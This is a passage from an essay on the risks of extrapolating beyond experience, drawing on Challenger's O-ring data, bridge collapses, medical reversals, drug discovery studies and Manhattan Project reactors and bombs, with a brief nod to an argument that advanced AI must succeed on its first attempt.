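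Junker (1998) points out another possible cause. Technicians tested the joints with compressed air before each flight. They raised the test pressure over the years, and the higher pressure may have blown holes in the putty that shielded the rings. All four cold launches came after the last increase, but so did 11 warmer ones, only two of which had damage. The test pressure alone therefore does not explain the pattern.

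It is less clear who read the record selectively. According to the Rogers Commission, managers compared only the flights with damage when they discussed the launch by telephone the night before. Stanford University's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* notes that nobody drew up the seven-flight table that night, and that Thiokol staff produced it later to illustrate the reasoning. Edward Tufte, an expert on charts, blamed Thiokol's engineers for failing to plot all the flights. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, replied that the engineers had calculated ring temperatures for only two past flights. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures months earlier and never received them. He was defending his own conduct, but the Commission's record of the meeting also shows him saying that he had been asking for more data on how the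 rings behaved.

The engineers still rightly advised against launching below 53 degrees, because that was the limit of their experience. A laboratory test also gave them a physical reason to worry. When a metal plate moved away from a compressed ring, the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But rings had held in four ground firings at 47 to 50 degrees, and somebody on the call objected that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75 degrees. Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger when asked, and Thiokol's managers overruled him. He told the Rogers Commission that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

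### How uncertain was the risk at 31 degrees?

In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, estimated what the full record implied. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints their introduction, in which they ask how likely a catastrophic failure would have been at 31 degrees. They began with the chance, p, that a given ring would suffer damage at temperature T. A standard model for this kind of data, fitted to the 23 flights, gives

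ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 T

At 31 degrees the right-hand side is 1.50, so p is about 0.82. Damage to a ring leads to disaster only if gas also gets past the backup ring. Allowing for the further steps, Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees. They estimated that waiting until the joint reached 60 degrees would have cut the chance to about 2 percent.

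These figures look more precise than they are. The same fit yields a range of plausible values at each temperature:

| Temperature | Estimated chance of damage to a ring | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 5% | 2–10% |
| 53°F | 26% | 9–56% |
| 31°F | 82% | 16–99% |

The range widens because a small change in a curve's slope makes a large difference far from the data. Leaving out just the damaged flight at 75 degrees raises the estimate at 31 degrees from 82 to 96 percent. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* shows that one textbook's slightly different count of the damage gives 99 percent.

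Even these ranges assume that the curve keeps the same shape below 53 degrees, which no earlier flight could confirm. Rubber might stiffen abruptly at some temperature, or ice might form in the joint. Temperature was also not the only factor. In small-scale tests after the accident, the Rogers Commission found that rings usually sealed at 25 degrees when the joint started with a wide gap, but not when it started with a narrow one.

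The uncertainty did not justify launching. If each ring had only a 16 percent chance of damage, and the rings behaved independently, the chance of damage to at least one of the six would still have been about 65 percent. The 24 earlier flights without a disaster were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A shuttle with a 12 percent chance of exploding on each flight would have about a one in twenty chance of surviving 24 flights. None of those flights had been nearly as cold, either.

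### A failure every thirty years?

In 1977, the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that several famous bridge failures had occurred roughly thirty years apart. Besides the Dee, Quebec and Tacoma, their list included the Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in a storm in 1879 with a train on it, and two steel box-girder bridges that collapsed during construction in Wales and Australia in 1970. In each case, engineers had used a successful design for years, gradually building larger versions. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that had been minor in the early bridges of each type became decisive as the bridges grew.

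They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to forget why the previous one had been careful, but they offered the timing as a point for discussion and admitted it might be coincidence. Petroski took the timing more seriously and predicted another major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck.

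The intervals between the five dates are strikingly regular, at 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the first and last dates are fixed and the three between them fall at random, all four intervals will be between 28 and 33 years only about once in 4,000 tries. But Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents and picked a few that fitted their account of how designs fail. Suppose that 20 collapses between 1847 and 1970 could have qualified. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of them, so even if their dates were random, the chance of finding a set this regular could be as high as 29 percent. With so few cases, the strength of the pattern depends mainly on how freely Sibly and Walker could choose, which nobody can now measure.

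A prediction is a better test of the thirty-year cycle, because nobody can choose the cases in advance. Petroski predicted that a cable-stayed bridge would collapse around 2000, but none did. He instead counted two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so much under crowds in 1999 and 2000 that officials had to close them. People push slightly sideways with each step, and when the bridges began to move, walkers fell into step with the motion and made it worse. This fits the idea of a neglected effect very well, but neither bridge collapsed. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date might still fit his prediction. He later excluded it because its designers had simply made some steel plates too thin. A forecast is hard to refute if it can count a swaying footbridge and leave out a fatal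 collapse. The thirty-year cycle is weakly supported, but the account of how the failures happened doesn't depend on it.

### Safety factors, proof loads, models and small steps

Engineers protect against errors in their calculations in several ways, most commonly with a safety factor, which is the load that should break a structure divided by the largest load they expect. The factor was about 1.5 for the Dee's castings, and a modern analysis of another iron bridge, from 1859, found a factor of about 4 despite heavy rust. A large factor covers weak material, bad workmanship and heavier traffic than planned. It protects much less against a kind of failure that the designer has not considered, because the calculation then compares the wrong quantities. The Tacoma bridge, for example, had plenty of strength to spare against a steady wind but still collapsed.

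The shuttle program misused the idea of a safety factor. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, claimed a margin of about two and a half, because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.125 inches cut out of it, while the worst erosion in that type of joint was 0.053 inches. Earlier reviews had compared a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with a test at 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches, far more than had been predicted or tested. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the designers had misunderstood the joint, and a ratio between two amounts of erosion was not really a safety factor.

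Another protection is the proof load, a deliberate overload before a structure goes into service. Boiler inspectors did this with cold water, and NASA's contractor pressurized every booster segment to 112 percent of its maximum working pressure. Proof loads are good at exposing weak parts, but only under the kind of load applied. Three linked trains weighing about 90 tons crossed the Dee Bridge safely at its opening, but that test could not reveal a crack that would grow over months, and it took place before the extra stone was added. After the collapse, a royal commission found that cast iron which bore a steady load well could break after fewer than 900 repeated bendings. In Paris, 150 people danced on the Passerelle Solferino before it opened, to a beat chosen to bring out dangerous vibrations, but the test did not reveal the vibration that ordinary walkers caused.

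Scale models let engineers find mistakes at less expense, but they do not reproduce everything. A bridge built at one-hundredth of its size from the same materials is stressed only one-hundredth as much by its own weight, so the model may stand easily where the real bridge would fall. The Rogers Commission likewise warned that its small test joints did not faithfully reproduce a full-size booster. At Tacoma, the model tests came too late. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, was testing models in 1940 because the bridge was rolling, and he had just proposed ways to let the wind flow past the deck more smoothly when the bridge fell.

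The remaining precaution is to go in small steps. Quebec's span was only about 5 percent longer than the Forth's, and the Dee's about 10 percent longer than its predecessors'. Small steps are safe if trouble grows gradually and people stop when they see it. But buckling gives little warning, because a column can look sound at one load and collapse at a slightly larger one. A small increase in length can also hide larger changes in weight or construction. When there was a warning, people often explained it away. Stephenson blamed bad casting for an early crack in one of the Dee's girders, and shuttle managers treated each new kind of damage as part of their experience, so the range they thought safe kept growing.

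### Which variable is about to matter?

More calculation would not necessarily have helped. *Failed Bridges* (The Happy Pontist, 2010) quotes the engineer Joachim Scheer, who found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". Scheer attributes most failures to rashness or to a possibility nobody considered. *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (Petroski, 1995) observes that the period from the 1840s to the 1930s brought major advances in analysis, large increases in size and some of the worst bridge failures ever.

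A theory makes extrapolation safer when engineers can tell from it which variable is about to matter. Boisjoly's understanding was rough, but he knew that cold rubber responds slowly and that the seal had to respond quickly, so he could identify temperature as the danger even though he could not calculate the risk. Moisseiff could calculate a great deal, but his equations left out the motion of the air around a twisting deck. That effect had been small on earlier bridges, so the equations' accuracy there did not reveal the omission.

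John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had no theory of that motion either. In the 1850s he studied suspension bridges that had failed, concluded that wind was the greatest danger to them, and stiffened his own with trusses and diagonal stays. Later designers thought the stays redundant and left them out. When engineers replaced the Tacoma bridge in 1950, they first tested models of the new bridge in a wind tunnel and gave it deep, open trusses.

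## How many unexplained techniques failed and were forgotten?

Most techniques that fail leave no record like that of a large bridge collapse, which investigators write reports on and engineers study for generations. People stop using these techniques, and a historian a century later may never find out that they existed. LeCun's examples of inventions that came before their theories, such as the telescope and the steam engine, could be the few successes among a great many failures. Generalizing from them alone would risk survivorship bias, the error of judging a class of things only by those that lasted long enough to be noticed.

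To get onto a list like LeCun's, a technique must have worked, and usually someone must also have explained it since, because people seldom say that something "worked before anyone could explain it" until somebody has explained it. General anesthesia is an exception. The list cannot include techniques that only seemed to work, because nobody will ever explain why a useless technique works.

### A calculation with invented numbers

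Suppose people use 1,000 techniques that nobody can explain, and 300 of them are sound, meaning that they do what their users think they do. Suppose also that 90 percent of the sound techniques and 60 percent of the unsound ones look successful to their users. These numbers are invented, but 60 percent is not absurd. Almost any cold remedy looks successful, because colds go away on their own.

| | Techniques | Look successful |
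|---|---|---|
| Sound | 300 | 270 |
| Unsound | 700 | 420 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 |

A technique that looks successful therefore has a 270/690 chance of being sound, or 39 percent. That is only a little better than the 30 percent chance for a technique picked blindly. What matters is the ratio of the two success rates:

odds after seeing success = odds before × (0.9/0.6)

If users had a stricter test, which only 5 percent of unsound techniques passed, 270 sound techniques and 35 unsound ones would look successful, so a technique that looked successful would have an 89 percent chance of being sound. A Cornish mine owner who paid for coal by the bushel had a test of this kind, unlike a doctor treating a disease that most patients survive.

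Suppose scientists have explained half of the 270 sound techniques that looked successful. A historian who collects techniques that "worked before they were explained" will find 135, all sound. If only 30 of the original 1,000 had been sound, the historian would find 13 or 14, again all sound. The length of the list would be informative only to someone who knew how many techniques people had tried.

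LeCun's examples do support his narrower point that a method without a theory can be worth using. The steam engine alone is enough to show that. But the examples don't show how likely the next unexplained method is to work. People may also have lost sound techniques that looked like failures, as happens with 30 techniques in the invented case.

### Bloodletting, radium and lobotomy

Doctors bled patients for more than two thousand years. *Once upon a time, inflammation* lists Hippocrates, Galen, Avicenna and Maimonides among the supporters of bloodletting. In the sixteenth century Ambroise Paré bled a young man 27 times in four days. Guy Patin, a seventeenth-century dean of the Paris medical school, bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy and his son twenty times for a fever, and said that no remedy in the world worked so many miracles.

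In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a physician in Paris, counted what happened to his pneumonia patients. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* quotes the figures. Of 41 patients first bled in the first four days of the illness, 18 died (44 percent). Of 36 first bled between the fifth and ninth days, 9 died (25 percent). Louis called this result "frightful", since early bleeding was supposed to save lives. He checked whether age, the severity of the disease or other treatments could explain it, and decided they could not. He concluded that bleeding had only a very limited effect on pneumonia.

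Louis's numbers are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Anyone first bled on the fifth day had already survived until then, so his comparison has a small survivorship bias of its own. He also had no group of patients who were not bled. His figures do count against the large benefit that doctors claimed for early treatment.

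Louis's later series of patients did better than his earlier one, and he credited a medicine containing antimony. A reviewer in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals* thought it obvious that the more vigorous bleeding had been more successful. A speaker in the *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* accepted that the number of recoveries is no test of a treatment if patients tend to recover anyway. But the speaker would not apply this to bleeding for pneumonia, because nobody had shown that patients with the severe form tended to recover by themselves. Finding out required leaving patients alone, which Joseph Dietl did in Vienna in the 1840s. He reported that about 7 percent of those patients died, compared with about 20 percent of the ones he bled.

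Radium tonics looked successful because the harm took years to appear. In the late 1920s William Bailey sold several hundred thousand bottles of Radithor, water with radium dissolved in it. Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist, started taking it on a doctor's advice after injuring his arm, felt much better, and drank about 1,400 bottles. His jaw then began to disintegrate, and he died in 1932.

Lobotomy looked successful partly because the people who performed it also judged the results. In 1936 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz reported on his first 20 psychiatric patients, whose frontal lobes he had cut or damaged. After following them for a few months at most, he considered seven cured and seven improved. Surgeons went on to operate on roughly 40,000 Americans, and Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949. Many patients became calmer, which counted as improvement in a crowded asylum even if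 they had lost the ability to run their own lives.

These cases fill in part of what LeCun's list omits, but they are awkward examples of unexplained techniques because their users thought they could explain them. Users believed that bleeding removed bad or excess blood, that radium stimulated the body, and that cutting nerve fibers broke up fixed patterns of thought. Bloodletting, Radithor and lobotomy are also notorious. Choosing them is no fairer than choosing the steam engine, so it would be better to count cases than to pick them.

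### How often do doctors have to reverse themselves?

For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these (40 percent), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, which the researchers called a reversal. Another 138 (38 percent) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

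The share of reversals in the journal is probably higher than the share in medicine as a whole, because researchers seldom run an expensive trial of a practice that nobody doubts, such as setting broken bones, and a leading journal probably prefers surprising results. Advisory Board (2013), a health care research firm, therefore misread the result when it reported that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective.

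*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the count to *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and to the *New England Journal* for the years after the first review. Unlike the first review, it included only randomized trials, the kind that drug regulators normally require. It excluded 19 apparent reversals because a systematic review of the evidence had contradicted them, leaving 396. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted reversals in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

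| Review | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

One reversal concerned the thigh-length compression stockings that guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5 percent of those who did not. The stockings also caused injuries and other problems.

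Other reversals are more doubtful. A British trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties counts as one because its estimate of the benefit was not statistically significant. But that estimate was a 17 percent reduction in deaths from breast cancer, with a plausible range from a 34 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from age 40. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals, while the rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

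Even the lowest figure, 13 percent, is high for practices that doctors had already adopted and presumably thought successful. But the reviewers did not record whether anyone knew how each practice worked, so their figures don't measure how often unexplained techniques fail.

### Where do new drugs come from?

Two studies of drug discovery come closer to that question. In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined the 259 drugs that American regulators approved from 1999 to 2008. Fifty were conventional, small-molecule drugs that worked in a new way. Researchers had found 17 of these by choosing a target, such as an enzyme, and looking for something that acts on it. They had found 28 by testing compounds for the desired effect, roughly as Boots found ibuprofen. This was a surprise, because the industry had concentrated on targets during those years. Among the 164 drugs that followed an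 existing one, 83 came from a known target and 30 from testing for effects. Apparently it's easier to improve on a drug when you know what it acts on.

*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) extended the period to 2013 and got a different result. Of 113 drugs that were the first of their kind, 78 came from work on a target and 33 from work without one. The results differ partly because this count included 33 biologics, such as antibodies, all of which came from work on a target. The definitions were also stricter. Of the 33 drugs found without a target, 25 began with compounds whose effects researchers already partly knew, and only eight came from testing large numbers of compounds blindly.

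Both studies counted approved drugs and left out failed projects, so neither gives a success rate. If companies started ten projects with a target for every one without, trial and error would have had a much higher success rate in both the study that counted 28 drugs found without a target and 17 with one, and the study that counted 33 without and 78 with. Every drug in both studies also had to pass clinical trials, however it was found.

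### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two American agencies tried to measure how much science had contributed to technology, and they reached opposite conclusions. Their work is relevant to how typical LeCun's examples are.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined the development of 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a cargo plane. Teams of scientists and engineers identified what was new in each system compared with its predecessor, then traced it back to "events", in which somebody had an idea and tested it. Of the 710 events, 91 percent were research in technology rather than science. The teams found very little sign that recent research done purely for knowledge had improved the systems.

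*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemical technique). About 70 percent of the events behind them were research with no practical mission. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that kind of research, sponsored the study.

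The studies disagree mainly because they looked back over different lengths of time. Hindsight considered only events after 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that research without a practical mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. A study that looks back about 20 years will miss most of that research. Hindsight also compared each weapon with the previous model, which left out anything that both models depended on. Its final report acknowledges this, and adds that counting every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations in the weapons would give a total far larger than the number of recent events.

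Neither count establishes what share of technology depends on science. A sponsor that needs only five innovations could find cases that suit it, and Hindsight gave the transistor no more weight than a minor component. Both studies also started from successes. The Hindsight report acknowledges this and says that the conditions it found behind successful research would not guarantee success elsewhere.

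Hindsight did find that, as with the steam engine, the scientific research that proved useful was often a "mop-up" effort, in which engineers already used a technology with some success but "didn't understand in detail how or why it worked". Noisy torpedo propellers, for example, led to studies of how bubbles form in fast-moving water, which led to quieter propellers.

### When the mechanism seemed clear

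Treatments can also fail when doctors have a plausible mechanism for them, which complicates any argument from bloodletting that doctors should wait for one. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, when the heart's rhythm breaks down altogether. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the belief that they prevented deaths. The reasoning was sensible, and a doctor could watch the extra beats disappear on a monitor.

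Earlier trials had been too small to show whether patients lived longer, according to Wiki Journal Club. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to find out. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes the design:

1. Doctors at 27 centers enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats but few or no symptoms from them.
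2. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed went on to the main trial, which gave the drugs every chance to succeed.
3. Chance then decided whether the patient got the drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, and neither patient nor doctor knew which.

In April 1989 the organizers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is one extra death for about every 21 people who took the drugs. If the drugs had made no difference, a gap that large would arise about once in 10,000 trials. The organizers continued giving moricizine until August 1991, then stopped it too because of excess deaths.

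Nobody had noticed this danger in ordinary practice. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) points out that the drug companies' data on more than 3,000 earlier patients gave no indication of it. A doctor with 20 patients on these drugs would have seen about one extra death in ten months, and would naturally have blamed the heart disease.

A less deadly example from the list that Herrera-Perez and colleagues compiled is a machine that compresses a patient's chest. It ought to save more lives than paramedics, whose compressions become slower and shallower as they tire. But in a trial published in 2006, 3.1 percent of patients treated with the machine left the hospital with good brain function, against 7.5 percent of those who received manual compressions. In a later, larger trial, the two methods were about equally good.

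### Testing or explaining?

Nobody knows what share of unexplained techniques are sound, and no count described here was designed to find out. The medical cases do suggest that a believable mechanism is weak evidence for a treatment. Doctors could offer one for bleeding, radium, lobotomy and encainide, just as they could for treatments that work. In the invented example, success changed the odds only to the extent that sound techniques succeeded more often than unsound ones, and the same reasoning applies to having a mechanism. Passing a large randomized trial is stronger evidence because a useless treatment is much less likely to do it.

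This probably applies less to engineering. Carnot's theory and quantum electrodynamics have both matched many measurements. The reasoning behind encainide correctly predicted that the extra heartbeats would stop, but nobody had checked whether reducing them would also reduce deaths.

An explanation is still valuable after a trial, because a trial also covers only a limited range of cases. CAST included only people who had survived a heart attack. Cardiologists think that encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signal in damaged heart muscle, which can allow a fatal rhythm to develop. This gave them a reason to keep patients with damaged hearts off other drugs that act the same way, without running another deadly trial for each one. They could also justify still prescribing flecainide for certain rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy.

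## Why do projects that cannot afford a failed first attempt rely on theory?

When too many patients died in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, its organizers could stop the trial, and doctors could treat later patients differently. A first-attempt-critical project offers no such chance. Its first full-scale trial must succeed, because failure would rule out a second trial or cause unacceptable losses.

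Simple arithmetic shows why such projects are different. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of working, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, and ten give 97 percent. People usually do better than this because they learn from each failure. But if the first failure ends the project, the chance stays at 30 percent. To reach 97 percent, the builders would have to cut the risk of failure from 70 percent to 3 percent before trying anything at full scale.

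Repetition can even lower these projects' odds of success. A spacecraft that must complete 100 operations, each with a 99 percent chance of success, has only about a 37 percent chance of completing them all.

Whether a project must succeed on its first attempt depends partly on what counts as the project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is such a project, discusses this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but they get one chance at the company. The answer also depends on who bears the loss. A failed space probe may end a scientist's life's work, while the space agency goes on to launch others.

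### The first reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group set out to build a pile of graphite and uranium with k just above 1, in a squash court under a stadium in Chicago.

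They knew from theory that the pile would give them warning. When k is below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that eventually dies out, and the total number of neutrons in the chain is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The activity therefore rises steeply before the reaction can sustain itself.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the group first built thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction and used measurements from them to estimate how large the real one had to be. Then they built it in layers. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the center, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, they plotted R²/A, where R is the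 effective radius of the pile and A is the activity of the foil. As the pile nears its critical size, A heads toward infinity, which is hard to extrapolate, but R²/A falls toward zero along a line. By extending the line, they could predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself.

The pile reached that point at three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimate. The designers had allowed for too much material, which guarded against the pile failing to work but not against it starting unexpectedly. The nightly readings corrected the estimate in time. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalls in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that the crew had agreed to stop at the predicted layer and go home.

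On December 2, George Weil pulled the last control rod out in steps, most of them a foot or less. After each step, Fermi calculated where the pen recording the activity would level off, and he was right every time. In mid-afternoon he said the pen would keep climbing after the next step, and it did. The pile ran for 28 minutes at no more than half a watt.

The group also had several ways to stop the pile. Any one of its neutron-absorbing cadmium strips could shut it down. An automatic rod would drop in if the activity got too high, and it did so before lunch because someone had set the limit too low. A man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding another rod, and three more men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution. A small share of the neutrons also appear late, which slows the reaction. Smyth reports that with the control rod one centimeter past the critical position, the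 activity took about four hours to double.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists could not test for every danger in small steps. An atomic bomb would make the air around it extremely hot, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy at high enough temperatures. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, worried about this at one point.

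In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument that a nuclear bomb would not start a spreading fusion reaction in the air. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that electrons would radiate away. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they did not know a number, they deliberately chose a value that made ignition look more likely. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach.

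The three physicists calculated a limit rather than a prediction, so they needed to know only that nitrogen could not react faster than they had assumed. Such an argument can hold even when many of the numbers are uncertain, but not if everybody has overlooked a process. They acknowledged this by mentioning the "distant possibility" of some other way of burning, and they called further work "highly desirable".

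Their paper came a year after the first bomb test, so it cannot show what the physicists knew beforehand. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he has seen references to a 1943 report but not the report itself. In a 1991 interview described in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe said that they had already known such a fire was impossible. Teller sounded less certain in October 1945, when he told Fermi that the first test had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But Wellerstein points out that Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, and so had a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubts.

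They were right. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that no explosion could ignite the air or the oceans. Even if the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. The world's survival of the tests is much weaker evidence that the reasoning was good. It is an extreme case of survivorship bias, since nobody would have been left to record the other outcome.

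### Why they tested only one of the two bombs

The wartime project produced two kinds of bomb. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. Physicists were confident that this would work, and they could test the gun without using enriched uranium. They had barely enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so a full test would have used up the weapon. The complete bomb was untested until it exploded over Hiroshima, where it killed tens of thousands of people.

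Plutonium would have gone off too early in a gun, so the other bomb used explosives to squeeze it from all sides at once. This method was new and much harder to get right, so the project trusted it less than the gun. It tested the new design for that reason, and because the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were making enough plutonium to spare some for a trial. According to the National Park Service's *Hanford B Reactor Virtual Tour*, Hanford plutonium went into both the Trinity test in New Mexico and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

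### Xenon in the B Reactor

The B Reactor, the first of the Hanford reactors, was an enormous extrapolation from earlier reactors. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* gives its design power as 250 million watts, more than a million times that of Fermi's pile. A pilot reactor built in Tennessee between the two was designed for only one million watts.

In September 1944, soon after operators started the B Reactor, the reaction faded and stopped, then started again by itself some hours later. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, plotted the readings and saw the pattern of a radioactive substance decaying. Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* describes how the physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause:

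1. Splitting uranium produces radioactive iodine, among other things.
2. The iodine decays over several hours into a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons very strongly.
3. With enough xenon in the reactor, k falls below 1 and the reaction stops.
4. The xenon itself then decays, and the reaction can start again.

The amount of xenon depends on the power, and the pilot reactor had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect. Like the wind at Tacoma Narrows, it became decisive only in the larger version.

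DuPont's caution saved the reactor. Dale Babcock, who worked on the design for the company, recalls in an account published by the Nuclear Museum that he and a colleague doubted it would reach full power and proposed increasing the fuel tubes from 1,500 to 2,004. The shield blocks that the fuel passed through were just then ready for shipment. Some scientists complained that the company was being too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But loading the extra tubes added enough uranium to overcome the xenon, and the reactor delivered its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day.

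The extra tubes worked better against an unforeseen kind of failure than a bridge's safety factor usually does. Almost anything that might stop a reactor from reaching full power does so by using up neutrons, and more uranium makes up for the loss, whatever the cause. The reactor also failed safely, by shutting down, so the engineers could study the problem and try again.

### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that scientists expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Officials had based the exclusion zone and the positions of their ships on the predicted yield.

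*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) rejects as false the usual explanation that the designers left out a reaction. In that account, which appears on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog and in popular histories and some internal Los Alamos documents, the designers treated lithium-7, the more common of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, as if it did nothing. Bates and Chadwick, who both work at Los Alamos, recalculated the explosion with colleagues using modern programs and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own programs.

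The story was plausible because knowledge of lithium-7 was poor in March 1954, and by July the estimated rate of one of its important reactions had risen more than sixfold. Outsiders cannot check the new calculations, because weapons programs are secret, but two laboratories agree and neither has an obvious motive to blame a different mistake. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think the real cause may never be known.

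Some of the best physicists in the world were wrong about Castle Bravo's yield by a factor of more than two, and seventy years later physicists are still not sure why. That error is larger than the factor of 1.6 in the calculation about the atmosphere, but the two numbers are not really comparable. The predicted yield was a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction, while the 1.6 was the margin that remained after the physicists had exaggerated the danger. For a first attempt that must not fail, it is often easier to show that something stays below a limit than to predict its value. The planners at Bikini needed a generous upper limit on the yield, and they seem to have relied too much on the best estimate.

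### Two spacecraft lost at Mars

Spacecraft designers understand the relevant physics far better than anyone understood hydrogen bombs in 1954. They can test most parts on the ground, and they can often repair software by radio. NASA has still lost spacecraft to mistakes that these precautions did not catch.

The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars since 1976, but by 1982 its batteries were wearing out, so engineers sent new instructions for charging them. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains that the instructions overwrote the part of the computer's memory used to point the antenna. He dates the command to November 19, while NASA now gives November 11. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed and the other worked only through that antenna, so engineers could no longer reach the lander to correct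 the error.

Engineers used a simulation to work out where the antenna was probably pointing. They sent commands at high power, hoping that some would reach the antenna at an angle, and later wrote new software that let them send 30 commands every 20 minutes. They gave up after four months. The lander also had a program to contact Earth by itself if it received nothing for about two months. The engineers had added it in case the receiver failed, but it could not help much if the antenna pointed the wrong way.

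Yudkowsky compares remote repair to an airplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. The comparison fits what happened, but the lander had already worked for six years, far beyond its main mission, and its batteries were failing anyway. Being able to send it new instructions had been well worthwhile.

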